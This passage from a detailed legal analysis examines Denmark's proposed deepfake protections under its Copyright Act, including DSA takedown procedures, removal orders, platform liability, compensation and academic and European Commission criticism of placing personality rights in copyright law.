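For taking videos down, the bill relies on the procedure that platforms must already run under the Digital Services Act (DSA), according to the notes to the notified draft, *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*. It adds no procedure of its own. Anyone who wants compensation or a binding order still has to go to court.

### From a Danish ban to illegal content

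A national ban can make content illegal under the DSA even if the ban carries no penalty, as long as it is compatible with EU law. A video that infringes section 73a would therefore count as illegal content.

Article 6 of the DSA is an immunity, though people often describe it as a duty to remove illegal content. A hosting service, a company that stores material for its users, is not liable for what they post as long as it does not actually know that the material is illegal. Once it knows, it keeps the immunity only if it acts "expeditiously" to remove the material or block access to it. In a claim for damages, it can also lose the immunity if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. A platform that loses the immunity is liable only if a Danish court finds that it broke a Danish rule.

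Under Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act, member states may not require platforms to monitor everything their users post. Denmark therefore cannot order Instagram to compare every upload with the faces of Danes, and in practice somebody usually has to find a video before the platform removes it.

Article 16 requires every hosting service to offer an easy electronic way to report illegal content. A complete report includes the exact web address, an explanation of why the content is illegal, the reporter's name and email address, and a statement that the report is made in good faith. The report gives the platform actual knowledge only if a careful platform could tell from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the content is illegal.

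This condition makes section 73a more effective in clear cases than in doubtful ones. If the schoolteacher reports the fake video in which she recommends a party, and writes that she never agreed to it, a moderator can see the problem with little legal analysis. If a minister reports a lifelike video in which he says something absurd, the moderator has to consider the satire exception, and the platform could leave the video up without clearly losing its immunity. This somewhat weakens the fear that the bill would force platforms to remove satire, although a cautious platform may remove it anyway.

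### One video from report to judgment

Suppose the law is in force, and on Monday 1 March 2027 a stranger posts the video of the schoolteacher on a large platform with its EU headquarters in Ireland. She finds it on Wednesday and uses the platform's form to report it as illegal content. She gives the link, cites section 73a, and writes that she never said these words and gave nobody permission to imitate her.

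A friend of the person imitated could send the same report, because Article 16 is open to anyone, but the friend's word about her consent carries less weight than her own. She does not need to document her refusal. The rule that the sharer must prove consent binds courts, not moderators, but it is a good reason for moderators not to ask her for evidence that hardly anyone could produce.

The platform makes the first decision, based on the report, the video and what it knows about the account. It must handle the report in a timely, careful and objective way, tell her the result without undue delay, and disclose whether it used automated tools. The DSA sets no deadline in hours or days for these steps.

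Platforms commonly check reported material against their own terms before they consider any country's law. If a video breaks those terms, the platform usually removes it worldwide. If the platform finds only a breach of Danish law, it may block the video just for users in Denmark. The parties accepted this limit in the agreement Kulturministeriet published in June 2025. The teacher's cousin in Malmö could then still watch the video, so it would help the teacher to report it under the platform's terms as well.

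If the platform removes the video on Friday, it must send the stranger its reasons and explain how he can challenge them. If it refuses to remove the video, it must tell the teacher how to challenge that decision. Whoever loses has at least six months to complain, free of charge, through the platform's internal system. The platform then decides again, and it may not leave this second decision to software alone. The stranger could submit as evidence a message in which the teacher agreed to the video, and she could submit the photograph from the school's website that he animated. The DSA sets no fixed deadline for this decision either, and small companies do not have to offer the complaint system.

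Either of them can then go to an out-of-court dispute body, a private organisation that a national authority has certified. It decides from the file and the parties' submissions. It normally has 90 days, or up to 180 in very complex cases, so if it receives the teacher's complaint on 1 April, it should decide by 30 June. She pays little or nothing, and the platform pays the fees if she wins. The decision is not binding, so the platform can leave the video up even if it loses.

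Neither side has to try these routes before going to court. The teacher can sue the stranger if she knows who he is. She would have to show that the video is realistic and imitates her, and he would have to prove consent or argue that an exception applies. The notified draft leaves jurisdiction to the general rules. Under EU case law, people whose personality rights are violated online can generally sue where their centre of interests is, which for her is Denmark. It is uncertain whether a court would treat a right in the Copyright Act the same way.

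If the platform removed the video and the stranger wants it back, he would normally sue the platform rather than the teacher. The court would then decide whether Danish law or the platform's own terms allowed the removal.

No rule sets a deadline for judgment, and an ordinary civil case can easily take more than a year. The teacher's quickest option in court is an interim injunction under the Administration of Justice Act. To get one, she must show it is probable that the video infringes her right and that she cannot wait for a full trial. If the stranger is anonymous, she would have to seek the injunction against the platform, whose lawyers may argue that a Danish court cannot order it to act.

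### Fast removal without a deadline

B.T. reported fast removal as a central aim, but neither the July 2025 draft nor the notified draft sets a time limit for it. It is unconfirmed whether the tabled bill does. The 90 days for dispute bodies start only after the platform has made its decision. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images after a valid request.

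A Danish deadline would be hard to reconcile with the DSA, which is meant to set the same duties for platforms throughout the EU. The minister therefore has to rely on the DSA's requirement that platforms act "expeditiously". How quickly a platform must act depends on the case. One that takes four days to act on an obvious fake on the eve of an election is in a weaker position than one that takes as long to act on something that may be parody. A court would assess whether the platform acted quickly enough only afterwards.

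The bill can still save time by shortening the legal explanation. Had sections 65a and 73a been in force, the Danish Rights Alliance could have cited a rule in its first message about David Bateson's cloned voice. Organisations can also apply to a national authority to become "trusted flaggers", whose reports platforms must prioritise. A person who asks such an organisation for help may get an answer sooner than one who reports alone.

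Quick removal helps less if the same video is uploaded again. A report covers only the addresses it lists, and Article 8 means that the platform does not have to search everything else it hosts for copies. However, the EU Court of Justice held in a 2019 case about insults to an Austrian politician on Facebook that a national court may order a host to remove identical copies of unlawful content. The order may also cover versions with essentially the same message, as long as the host does not have to assess them independently.

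### Who can fine a platform

DSA-tilsynet, the Danish authority that Stones Law named alongside the European Commission, would in practice have little role in supervising the platforms most people have in mind. The DSA gives that job to the authority in the country where a platform has its main EU establishment, and Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X are all established in Ireland. The teacher can complain about any of them to DSA-tilsynet, which would have to pass the case to its Irish counterpart.

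The European Commission can also act against platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Fines can reach 6 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

The Commission and the national authorities examine whether a platform meets its duties under the DSA, for example by running a usable reporting system and answering reports. They do not hear appeals about single videos. One wrong decision about the teacher's video would be unlikely to lead to a fine, but routinely ignoring Danish reports might. The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned the platform's blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data, not a failure to remove content.

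In an ongoing case closer to the teacher's situation, the Commission provisionally found in October 2025 that Facebook and Instagram had made it unnecessarily difficult to report illegal content, with extra steps and confusing design. The Danish bill cannot change the reporting process, and a new right is of little use to people who give up halfway through it.

### Removal orders under section 84

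Section 84 of the Copyright Act was written for physical copies. It lets a court order infringing copies withdrawn from the market, permanently removed from it, destroyed or handed over to the injured party. The notified draft extends the section to section 73a and adds a fifth option, removing a copy from the medium on which it was made available. Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*, a law firm note, confirms that the July 2025 draft offered these orders for both the general protection and the performers' protection.

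The ministry defines "medium" to include social media, content-sharing services, file-sharing platforms and analogue devices. The infringer pays for the removal unless there are special reasons against it, and receives no compensation. The court must consider whether the order is proportionate to the infringement and how it affects third parties. If a two-hour documentary contains ten unlawful seconds of a cloned voice, a court should therefore normally have those seconds cut before it considers removing the film.

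It is less clear whom the order binds. The notes say that a copy can be removed from a platform, but they do not say that the platform must carry out the order if it was not a party to the case. Under section 271 of the Criminal Code, by contrast, if a person convicted of identity abuse has no access to the material, the court can impose the duty to delete it on whoever does. The notes to section 84 mention no similar rule.

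If the stranger has lost the password to his account, the teacher may win her case against him and still need the platform's help. She would usually get it, because a judgment is far better evidence of illegality than her own report. The DSA also lets national courts order a host to end an infringement, even while the host keeps its immunity from liability. She would be safest including the platform in the case from the beginning.

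Section 84 also covers tools and materials that have been used mainly to produce or use unlawful copies. Making an imitation of a singer at home is lawful under the bill, so a court could hardly order the destruction of a voice model trained only on her merely because it can produce one. But if the model's owner has used it almost only for tracks that he posted without her consent, she has a reasonable argument that it is such a tool.

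The Culture Committee could still clarify who must carry out a removal order. It is unconfirmed whether the committee has proposed any amendment on hosting services, or whether the tabled bill keeps the draft's wording of section 84.

### When the platform itself is liable

The drafts treat platforms differently depending on which right the imitation infringes. For performers, section 65a(3) of the notified draft applies section 52c of the Copyright Act, which implements Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. Under that article, large content-sharing services are responsible for the works that users upload. They escape liability only if they make their best efforts to get permission and to keep out works that rightholders have identified. They must also act quickly on a sufficiently substantiated notice and make their best efforts to stop the same work from being uploaded again.

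A singer who had sent YouTube the details of a fake song could therefore demand that YouTube try to keep the song from returning, but the schoolteacher could not, because section 73a does not refer to section 52c. If her video reappears at a new address, she has to report it again unless she has a court order that covers copies.

The ministry acknowledged that this part of the draft goes further than the directive requires. This part probably contributed to the Commission's objections. Preiss (2026) reported in *EU asks Denmark to revise deepfake draft law* that the Commission thought the draft risked expanding platform liability.

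A platform may still become liable under section 73a if it ignores a good report. In a 2021 judgment on YouTube, the EU Court of Justice held that a platform is not normally the one making its users' uploads available to the public. But it may be if it knows specifically that a protected work is on its service unlawfully and does not promptly remove it. Section 73a borrows the term "making available" from copyright law, so a Danish court could reason the same way about the teacher's video. EU law would not require the court to do so, because her face is not a copyright work.

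### Money for the person imitated

A performer would have an easier claim for money than an ordinary person. If someone infringes intentionally or negligently, section 83 of the Copyright Act gives the injured party a reasonable fee for the use, plus compensation for any further loss. The court must consider the injured party's lost profit and the infringer's unfair profit, and it can add compensation for non-financial harm.

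Section 83 applies to infringements of provisions that carry penalties under sections 76 and 77. When the ministry removed both new protections from the penalty rules, they would also have fallen outside section 83. The notified draft brings section 65a back under section 83 by naming it, but does not name section 73a. The omission appears deliberate, because the notes refer people who rely on the general protection to the civil courts for damages and compensation.

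Suppose a furniture chain imitates an actor's reading of a well-known poem in an advertisement. If she would normally have charged 60,000 kroner for such a reading, she can claim that amount even if she would have had no other work that week. If another client cancels a 30,000-kroner job because she now seems to work for a competitor, she can claim that too, bringing the total to 90,000 kroner before any compensation for non-financial harm.

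The schoolteacher does not charge a fee for recommending political parties, and the video has probably not cost her any income. Under the ordinary rules, she would have to prove a financial loss and show that the stranger's fault caused it. She could still seek compensation for the injury to her person or honour, which Danish courts award for unlawful violations but usually in modest amounts. A lawyer could easily cost her more than she wins. Her case would be stronger if the stranger had used her face to sell something, because she could then also rely on the older principle against unauthorised commercial use of a person's picture, which the bill leaves in force.

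### Why sharing carries no penalty

The draft excludes both new protections from the penalty rules of the Copyright Act. It amends section 77 as well as section 76, so that a person who imports copies of an imitated performance from abroad cannot be fined either. Section 76 also punishes certain breaches of section 52c, the rule on content-sharing services that the draft extends to imitated performances. Read literally, section 76 might allow a fine against a platform, but the ministry states in the notes that infringements of section 65a will not fall under the act's criminal provisions.

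The ministry does not separately justify this choice. A wish to protect people who share a deepfake by accident cannot fully explain it. Section 73a requires no intent, but section 76 punishes only intent and gross negligence, so an honest mistake would not normally have led to a fine even if section 76 had covered violations of section 73a.

Two other reasons for leaving out penalties are more convincing. The Criminal Code already covers many of the worst cases, including the sharing of manipulated sexual material, and a ban without penalties is easier to defend as a restriction on expression. The parties also wanted the rules mainly for getting content taken down, which does not require penalizing the person who shared it.

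Victims have to pursue the case themselves, including preparing the documents, as the ministry notes in the July 2025 draft that Folketinget published. The police would have no reason to investigate a breach of section 73a alone. A victim who does not know who posted the video may therefore need to find out whom to sue by reporting identity abuse under section 264 e and asking the authorities to take over the case.

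An anonymous sharer with no money has little to fear from section 73a. But the DSA requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, after warning them. For many sharers, losing an account with a large following would hurt more than a modest claim for compensation.

### Whether a copyright claim speeds removal

The best evidence that the legal basis of a report affects whether a platform removes an image comes from an American-style copyright procedure. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Qiwei and colleagues (2024) posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X. They reported 25 as copyright infringements and 25 as non-consensual nudity, which X's own rules prohibit. X removed all the images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others in more than three weeks.

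Chance cannot plausibly explain such a difference, even with only 25 images in each group. However, the study covers only one platform and only nude images. The people in them were invented, so no real victim could confirm that she had not consented. A copyright report also requires more formal statements than a nudity report, so the experiment cannot show which part of the copyright procedure made X act.

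The most likely explanation is American law. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a platform that promptly removes material after a formally correct notice is protected from claims for damages, which can reach 150,000 dollars per work for wilful infringement. The platform does not have to decide whether the claim is true. X faced no comparable risk if it ignored a report under its own nudity policy.

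This supports the ministry's general idea, because the bill would also give people a statute to cite where they might otherwise have only the platform's terms. But the result does not apply directly to Denmark. A report under section 73a must let the platform recognise that the content is illegal, so a formally correct notice is not enough. Compensation under Danish law is also much smaller, and the platform may have to consider whether the content is satire. Danes can already cite section 264 e, so the bill would add to their legal basis rather than create one.

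Placing the right in the Copyright Act would not by itself let the schoolteacher use the platforms' copyright forms. The American procedure requires the sender to declare, under penalty of perjury, that they act for the owner of an exclusive right that has allegedly been infringed, and under American law nobody owns a copyright in their own face. A platform could let its copyright staff handle reports under section 73a, but it could just as well put them in the general queue for illegal content. In that case, the speed that Qiwei and colleagues measured would be a poor guide to how long the schoolteacher would wait. People who took the original photograph themselves, as Stampe did, can already try the copyright form.

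European figures on platforms' first decisions are less encouraging. The Commission reported that in the first half of 2025, out-of-court dispute bodies overturned just over half of the platforms' decisions in the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Users choose which disputes to bring, so this does not mean platforms get half of all reports wrong. The figure also covers many kinds of content and includes cases brought by users who wanted their own posts restored.

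The DSA requires platforms to publish how many reports they receive for each type of illegal content and the median time they take to act. Once the Danish law has been in force for a year, researchers could compare the median times from before and after it took effect, ideally alongside those from a country that has no such rule. They would also need to count rejected reports, because a platform that quickly removes a few obvious fakes and rejects all other reports could still have a short median time.

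## Whether a face and a voice belong in copyright law

The plan became known abroad as copyright in one's own face. The Guardian ran the headline *Denmark to tackle deepfakes by giving people copyright to their own features* in June 2025, and Universiteit Leiden published *Copyright over your own face and voice* that November. After Stampe tabled the bill, World IP Review ran the headline *Denmark targets AI deepfakes with landmark personality rights bill* and, just below it, described the bill as giving citizens "automatic IP rights".

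The bill would put a new right in the Copyright Act, but it would not turn a face or a voice into a work, so the phrase "copyright to your own face" is wrong. Under the case law of the EU Court of Justice, a work has to be its author's own intellectual creation, made through free and creative choices. A person's natural face is not created that way. If a face were a work, its owner would control copying as well as publication, and a tourist photographing Copenhagen harbour might need permission from everyone in the picture. The law firm Gowling WLG warned that copyright in a likeness would give exclusive rights over a person's actual identity and block legitimate uses. Section 73a is far narrower because it restricts only the sharing of realistic imitations, not genuine photographs.

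The Copyright Act has had its present title since 1995. The notified *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* would add "etc." to it. The ministry explains that the new rights are "not to be designated as copyright" and that one of them is a personality right. It adds that the act already contains other rights that are not copyright. Section 73, for example, forbids publishing a work under a title or pen name that people could confuse with an earlier one. The new title would have no legal effect of its own, but the ministry's explanation is its clearest statement of what section 73a is.

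The list of amendments in the July 2025 draft, which Folketinget published, does not open with the new title, so the ministry apparently added it after the consultation. It is unconfirmed whether the tabled bill keeps the title. Karttunen (2026) wrote, clumsily but accurately, of "new personality rights utilising copyright law" in *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes*, a briefing for the European Parliamentary Research Service.

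### Hugenholtz's argument

Bernt Hugenholtz, an emeritus professor of intellectual property law at the University of Amsterdam, published the best-known criticism on 6 August 2025, while the consultation was still open. His post on Wolters Kluwer's copyright blog, *Deepfake Bills in Denmark and the Netherlands*, makes roughly this argument:

1. Copyright and neighbouring rights exist mainly to get creative material used. They create markets in which people pay for licences.
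2. The Danish plan is meant to prevent a use, because deepfakes damage privacy, reputation and public trust.
3. The plan nevertheless gives people a right that they can license for money.
4. The law would therefore present deepfakes as a licensing opportunity and encourage what it should discourage.

Hugenholtz would use privacy law to address harm to privacy and reputation, and media or election law to address threats to democracy. He does not object to the extra right for performers, who already sell their performances and have no protection against digital copies of them.

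The first premise is true of most copyright business but overstated as a description of the law. A novelist who never publishes a manuscript can still use copyright to stop anyone else from publishing it. Copyright in continental Europe also includes moral rights, such as the right to object to degrading uses of a work, which protect the author's personal connection to the work rather than its market value. Denmark's moral rights are in section 3 of its copyright act. A right to refuse is therefore less foreign to copyright than Hugenholtz suggests.

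The second premise is correct, at least for the general protection. In its notes, the ministry writes about integrity, credibility and trust, and hardly mentions income for ordinary people.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which fits the Danish text badly. Consent under section 73a has to be specific, and the person can withdraw it at any time. The ministry also rules out collective licences. An investor would not pay much for permission that could be withdrawn next month. However, the ministry lets people transfer the consent and the right to use an imitation by agreement, so some trade in faces would be possible, though on terms that buyers will dislike.

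Hugenholtz has partly acknowledged this. In *Deepfakes: IP Is Not the Cure* (2026), an editorial for the journal GRUR International, he noted that the Danish general right requires strict consent, while performers could assign or license theirs. His clearest evidence of a commercial purpose is a passage on the digital shows of ABBA and Kiss in the explanatory memorandum to a Dutch proposal. The Danish ministry's notes on section 73a contain nothing similar.

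The editorial also argues that people do not create their own faces, so there is no achievement to reward. The European Commission took the same view in its comments on the notified draft, which Hugenholtz quotes. It wrote that an intellectual property right usually rewards its holder and sustains creativity, and that a power to stop imitations of a person would not meet those aims. But the Commission accepted that such a power might serve other public interests, so it objected to the kind of right, not to protection itself.

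Hugenholtz's other new argument is that an intellectual property right could undermine the stricter protection people already have. Under the GDPR, anyone can withdraw consent to the use of their data, whereas copyright contracts are normally binding. He imagines technology companies buying up the deepfake rights of ordinary citizens and later selling replicas of the dead to their families. But he ties that danger to the easy licensing in the Dutch proposal, and the Danish ministry has largely copied the GDPR's definition of consent.

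He also doubts that anyone needs a new right. People in countries like the Netherlands can already use image rights, data protection, tort law and criminal law, and a 2022 study for the Dutch Ministry of Justice concluded that existing Dutch law was sufficient. According to the study, the real problem was enforcement against anonymous people in unknown places. This objection would apply equally to a new section in the Danish Criminal Code, so it is not specific to copyright.

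### Creation, dignity and sale

Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro, legal scholars at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, have developed the point about creation furthest. In *Copyright or personality rights?* (2026), they argue that even neighbouring rights reward a contribution, such as a musician's performance or a record producer's work in organising and paying for the recording, while having a face involves no contribution. They concede that the argument is weaker for celebrities, who may have spent years and a good deal of money on their image.

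Critics who say that faces and voices don't belong in copyright law are probably right as a matter of classification, and the ministry seems to agree, given its explanation of the new title. It is less obvious whom the misclassification would hurt, because the harms these critics fear are mostly to the legal system: blurring copyright, confusing future European legislation, turning personal traits into commodities and drawing attention away from better rules.

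The choice between copyright and image rights could affect how real cases are decided. Copyright has a list of specific exceptions, such as quotation and parody, and a use that fits none of them is normally unlawful. Under image rights, a court instead weighs the person's privacy against freedom of expression and considers, for instance, how well known the person is and whether the publication contributes to a public debate. A documentary-maker with a good reason to show an imitation might therefore lose under copyright but win under image rights. The Danish draft combines both approaches in a copyright statute. Section 73a lists exceptions, but the ministry also wants courts to balance the interests in each case and interpret the section in line with the European Convention on Human Rights.

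Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro would rather build on rules like Spain's 1982 act on honour, privacy and one's own image. Once a Spanish court finds a violation, the act presumes non-financial harm, and the defendant cannot rebut the presumption. The court can also prohibit future violations and award the victim the profits from the violation. A warning that the material is fake does not by itself excuse the person who shares it. They also cite a German case in which the dubbing actor Manfred Lehmann sued the operator of a YouTube channel over an AI-generated copy of his voice. The Berlin Regional Court found that the copy violated his right to his own voice, and considered it irrelevant that software had produced it.

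These examples show that personality rights can cope with deepfakes, but the comparison with Denmark is a little unfair. The two scholars write that the Danish proposal expressly excludes compensation for ordinary people. In fact, it leaves section 73a out of the act's special rule on compensation, and the ministry refers victims to the general rules. Spanish law is still more generous, but that is because of what the Spanish parliament wrote in its act. The Folketing could write a presumption of harm into section 73a and keep the section in the copyright act.

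In the March 2026 post on Verfassungsblog, Alma Eggers is more worried about the break with European tradition, in which personality rights are not for sale. Several American states, by contrast, treat the commercial use of a person's identity as intellectual property. Eggers thinks Denmark is moving toward the American approach by making voice and image "potentially transferable and commercially exploitable".

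The notified draft does not provide for a sale of the whole right under section 73a. The European tradition is also partly commercial, since models and footballers have licensed their pictures for decades. Eggers notes that German and French law already recognise economic interests in a person's image, and Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro accept that people consent to uses of their image in return for pay.

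Eggers also doesn't want Denmark to give up the idea. Eggers argues in the post that the law protects a song much better than the singer's voice, and that courts struggle to calculate damages for a copied voice because there is no established price. Eggers would therefore accept an intellectual property right, particularly for performers, if it came with moral rights at least as strong as those of authors. Personality rights would still mainly cover pornographic deepfakes.

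Eggers argues in part that a deepfake copies only a person's outer "shell", which is easier to separate from the personality than a photograph of a real moment is. That may be true of a pop star's licensed avatar, but it does not fit Marie Watson's altered photograph, in which the body was meant to pass as hers.

### The case for the Copyright Act

The critics' preferred solution is difficult in practice because Denmark has no general statute on personality rights for the Folketing to amend. The basic principles are unwritten, and lawyers have to piece them together from judgments. Jakob Plesner Mathiasen, Johannes Stilhoff and Astrid Christine Bay, lawyers at the Danish firm Gorrissen Federspiel, made this point in a guest post on The IPKat in December 2025, adding that the lack of a statute has at times left the scope, duration and enforcement of the protection uncertain. The bill would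 settle the duration by setting it at 50 years after a person's death.

The three lawyers accept that the subject belongs to personality rights, but write that placing it in the Copyright Act "does not turn it into an actual copyright". They think the ministry chose that act mainly because the new protection touches interests that already matter in copyright law. They note that hardly anyone doubts that pornographic deepfakes are illegal, and that the Criminal Code has a clear rule against them. They think the bill would create similar clarity for realistic imitations that are not crimes, but that it is too early to know whether it will work in practice.

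German law offers some support for their view of the placement, since a rule there has evidently stood in a copyright statute for a long time without becoming copyright. As Eggers mentions, the German rules on the right to one's own image are in sections 22 and 23 of the Kunsturhebergesetz, a copyright act for works of art. German lawyers readily treat that right as a personality right.

The ministry argues that the general protection belongs in the Copyright Act because it is closely related to the performers' protection, and because the Act already regulates much of the material people use to make imitations. The first reason is sensible, because the same clip can infringe both sections. The second is weak, because a photographer's right in the original picture is no reason to put the sitter's right in the same act. The ministry may not have had much choice, since the political parties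 had already decided, in the June 2025 agreement published by Kulturministeriet, to act by amending the Copyright Act.

*Owning the Self*, a note by Axelsson from the law firm Schjødt, gives the most enthusiastic account of the advantages of using copyright law. People could claim compensation without having suffered reputational damage and use familiar procedures to get replicas removed. Platforms that failed to act could become liable. Some of these advantages are real, but they do not all come from copyright.

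A person shown in an intrusive but flattering fake benefits from not having to prove damage to their reputation. That advantage comes from the wording of section 73a, and to get compensation the person would still have to satisfy the ordinary rules on damages. The DSA sets the procedure for reporting material, regardless of which national law the material breaks. The Copyright Act's special liability rule for platforms would apply only to imitations of performances.

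The draft extends the court orders for removal in section 84 to the general protection by adding three words, "and Section 73a". A new act on personality rights would have needed its own provision for such orders, with its own uncertainties. This benefit is modest, but it is the clearest one that comes from putting the protection in copyright law.

Dirk Visser, quoted by Universiteit Leiden, makes a good argument for some kind of new legislation. A filmmaker who uses a deepfake of a famous actor without permission can satisfy the EU's AI Act by stating at the end of the film that it is a deepfake. Visser considers the GDPR inadequate too. His film example is awkward for the Danish bill, however, because a clear label might also take the film outside section 73a.

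At the request of Katrine Daugaard of Liberal Alliance, the Culture Committee asked the culture minister on 14 October 2025 to comment on Hugenholtz's criticism (Kulturudvalget, *Spørgsmål 26*, 2025). It also asked the minister to explain the apparent paradox of trying to stop sharing with a framework that traditionally supports it through licences and payment. Finally, it asked why the new rights belonged in the Copyright Act and in connection with Article 17 of the EU's copyright directive, which covers large content-sharing platforms.

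Kulturudvalget listed the question as unanswered that autumn, and no later answer from the minister has been confirmed. In the notified draft, the ministry answers parts of it by giving its two reasons for putting the protection in copyright law and connecting only the performers' protection to Article 17. The ministry does not address the paradox, although it could have given a fairly simple reply. Section 73a is a prohibition with an exception for consent, and many areas of law have such prohibitions without anyone taking them as an invitation to trade.

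### An actor who signs for life

Suppose that in 2028 a production company pays a 19-year-old actor 100,000 kroner for the right to make and publish digital replicas of her face, voice and performances for the rest of her life. At 30 she has become well known and wants to end the agreement.

If the company uses her face in an advertisement in which she doesn't perform, section 73a applies. Permission to use it for any purpose, for life, is probably not specific enough to count as consent. Even if it is, she can withdraw it at a price, like the woman who recorded the railway announcements.

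If the company puts her replica in a film role, it will rely on section 65a, under which she normally cannot withdraw. Its lawyers would therefore try to describe everything it makes as a performance, and her lawyers would answer that section 73a also applies.

Even under section 65a, she could object to degrading uses under section 3 of the act. People can give up this right only for uses that are limited in nature and extent, and a waiver for life and for all purposes would hardly qualify. Section 36 of the Danish Contracts Act also lets a court change or set aside an agreement that would be unreasonable to enforce. A judge might well apply it to a lifelong contract that a teenager signed at that price.

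Whether she can withdraw depends on the rule in each section, not on which act contains it. Both sections would be in the Copyright Act, yet she could withdraw under section 73a and normally not under section 65a. If the Folketing moved either section word for word into a new act on personality rights, her position under it would stay the same.

The copyright label might still influence a judge where the wording is unclear, as it is on how far contract law limits withdrawal. A judge who sees section 73a as a personality right may be more inclined to let a person out of her agreement than one who sees it as copyright. The ministry's explanation for adding "etc." to the title would then help her, but a sentence in section 73a limiting every licence to, say, five years would help her much more.

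### A private person who wants a video gone

The schoolteacher in the fake party video is in a different position, because nobody would pay to use her face. Hugenholtz thinks people like her have little to gain from the new right, given existing remedies.

He has a point about money. She charges no fee for her face, so adding section 73a to the act's compensation rule would help her only through the part on non-financial harm. The Spanish presumption of harm would suit her better.

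A person who wants a video removed does gain something, because a report under section 73a is simpler than one under section 264 e. But the same ban would work just as well in the Criminal Code or in a separate act.

The bill's confusion test can also hurt the person imitated, because a clear caption might defeat her claim. The ministry uses the test to defend the ban as a limited restriction on free expression, and it would have needed that defence in any statute. The copyright framework is therefore not clearly to blame, although confusion tests are common in intellectual property law and a statute based on dignity might have required only that people can recognise her.

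Whether section 73a counts as copyright or as a personality right could matter in one situation, a lawsuit against someone in another EU country. Suppose the stranger who posted the video of the teacher lives in Hamburg. If section 73a is a personality right, she can sue him in Denmark, her centre of interests, for all of her harm and ask the court to order the video removed. If it is copyright, she can still sue in Denmark, but a court that has jurisdiction only because damage occurred in its country can deal only with the damage there. It might therefore refuse to order him to take the video down everywhere, and she might have to sue him in Germany. The court would probably look at what section 73a protects rather than at the title of the act, which would favour her, but no court has yet had to decide.

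## How the bill fits EU law and compares with other countries' rules

The classification of section 73a also affects how far Denmark can enforce it against platforms based in other EU countries. EU law gives member states much more freedom to ban content than to regulate the companies that host it.

Section 73a fits this division because it forbids an act and leaves the platforms' duties to the Digital Services Act (DSA). The ban must still comply with the rest of EU law, including the e-Commerce Directive of 2000. Under that directive's country-of-origin principle, an online service is mainly subject to the law of the member state where it is established, which is Ireland for Facebook, TikTok and YouTube.

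In 2023, Google, Meta and TikTok relied on this principle against an Austrian law on illegal content. The EU Court of Justice held that a state may not impose general obligations on a whole category of services established elsewhere. A state may act against a particular service, for instance to protect a person's dignity, but must normally first inform the European Commission and ask the service's home state to act.

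The directive exempts copyright and neighbouring rights from the principle. If section 73a creates a neighbouring right, a Danish court can apply it to Instagram regardless of Irish law. If it creates a personality right, Meta could argue that it is not liable in Denmark for a video that is legal in Ireland. It could cite *eDate Advertising*, a 2011 case about personality rights online, in which the EU Court of Justice held that a service may not face stricter requirements than those of its home country.

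This makes the ministry's explanation of the act's new title awkward. The ministry is probably right to describe section 73a as a personality right, but doing so also gives the platforms an argument. That argument would not help the stranger who posted the fake video of the schoolteacher, because a private person who posts without payment is not an online service under the directive.

### The Commission's comments

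Denmark withdrew its first notification of the draft on 22 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Premature closure of the notification procedure* (2025), and submitted the current one on 31 October. Comments were open until 3 February 2026, according to a timeline by the Istanbul Bar Association (2026), and the Commission sent its comments that day.

The European Commission's broadest objection was to the use of copyright law. It asked Denmark to "consider using other instruments, other than copyright legislation" for personal characteristics, according to COMMUNIA's *European Commission echoes concerns about Danish copyright proposal on deepfakes* (2026). It was also concerned that Denmark was taking terms that EU law developed for works and performances, such as "making available to the public", and applying them to faces. ICTRecht's *The EC Pushes Back on Denmark*, a Dutch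 legal consultancy's summary, explains that these terms have one meaning throughout the EU, which a single state cannot change.

This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a French court would not have to read a copyright term differently in a case about songs just because Denmark uses the term in a rule about faces. The Copyright Term Directive also requires states to tell the Commission when they plan to create new neighbouring rights, so EU law allows for states doing this occasionally. The practical risk is that Danish courts would follow EU copyright rulings in cases about people's dignity, where those rulings may fit badly.

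The Commission's criticism of the performers' protection in section 65a is more damaging. The draft does not define an imitation of a performance. COMMUNIA quotes the Danish authorities as arguing that such an imitation "constitutes a manipulated reproduction" of the performance. EU law already gives performers a right over reproductions, and the Commission found it unclear how the new right relates to the existing one.

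EU law generally protects a performance for 50 years after it takes place, or 70 if it appears on a published sound recording. The Danish draft would protect performances against imitations until 50 years after the performer's death. If a singer gives an unrecorded concert in 2030 and dies in 2090, EU law would protect the concert through 2080 and the Danish rule through 2140. The Commission asked Denmark to review the term.

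Denmark could argue that section 65a is an entirely new right, so the EU term does not apply. Stressing that the right is new would make it harder to justify the draft's extension of Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive to section 65a. The Commission thought this extension would in effect make platforms filter for imitations of performances, which goes beyond what the EU legislature agreed. Denmark's legal position would be stronger if it dropped the link to Article 17 and relied on the DSA for both protections.

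The European Commission said that a label required by the AI Act should not influence whether an imitation counts as confusing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued opinion on Danish Bill amending Copyright Act*. This view would help victims, because a person in Marie Watson's position would keep her claim even if the altered picture carried the words "made with AI".

The ministry would have difficulty adopting this view. A ban that covers labelled imitations is wider than the one Denmark notified, and a state must notify a draft again if it makes the requirements more restrictive. National courts may refuse to apply a technical rule that the state failed to notify.

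The Commission chose to send comments, a milder response than a "detailed opinion", which would have extended the standstill. It can still take Denmark to the EU Court of Justice if the finished law breaches EU law, and a platform sued in Denmark can raise the same points in its defence.

It is unconfirmed whether Denmark replied in writing or changed the provisions on labels, platforms or the length of protection as a result. But Denmark clearly did not accept the main suggestion, because the bill Stampe tabled eight months after the comments still amends the Copyright Act and still has both protections. ICTRecht had concluded in its summary that copyright in one's own face appeared to be "off the table".

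### What other kinds of rule already reach

Several European rules already address deepfakes without relying on a person's right over their own face. Their overlap with the bill is limited.

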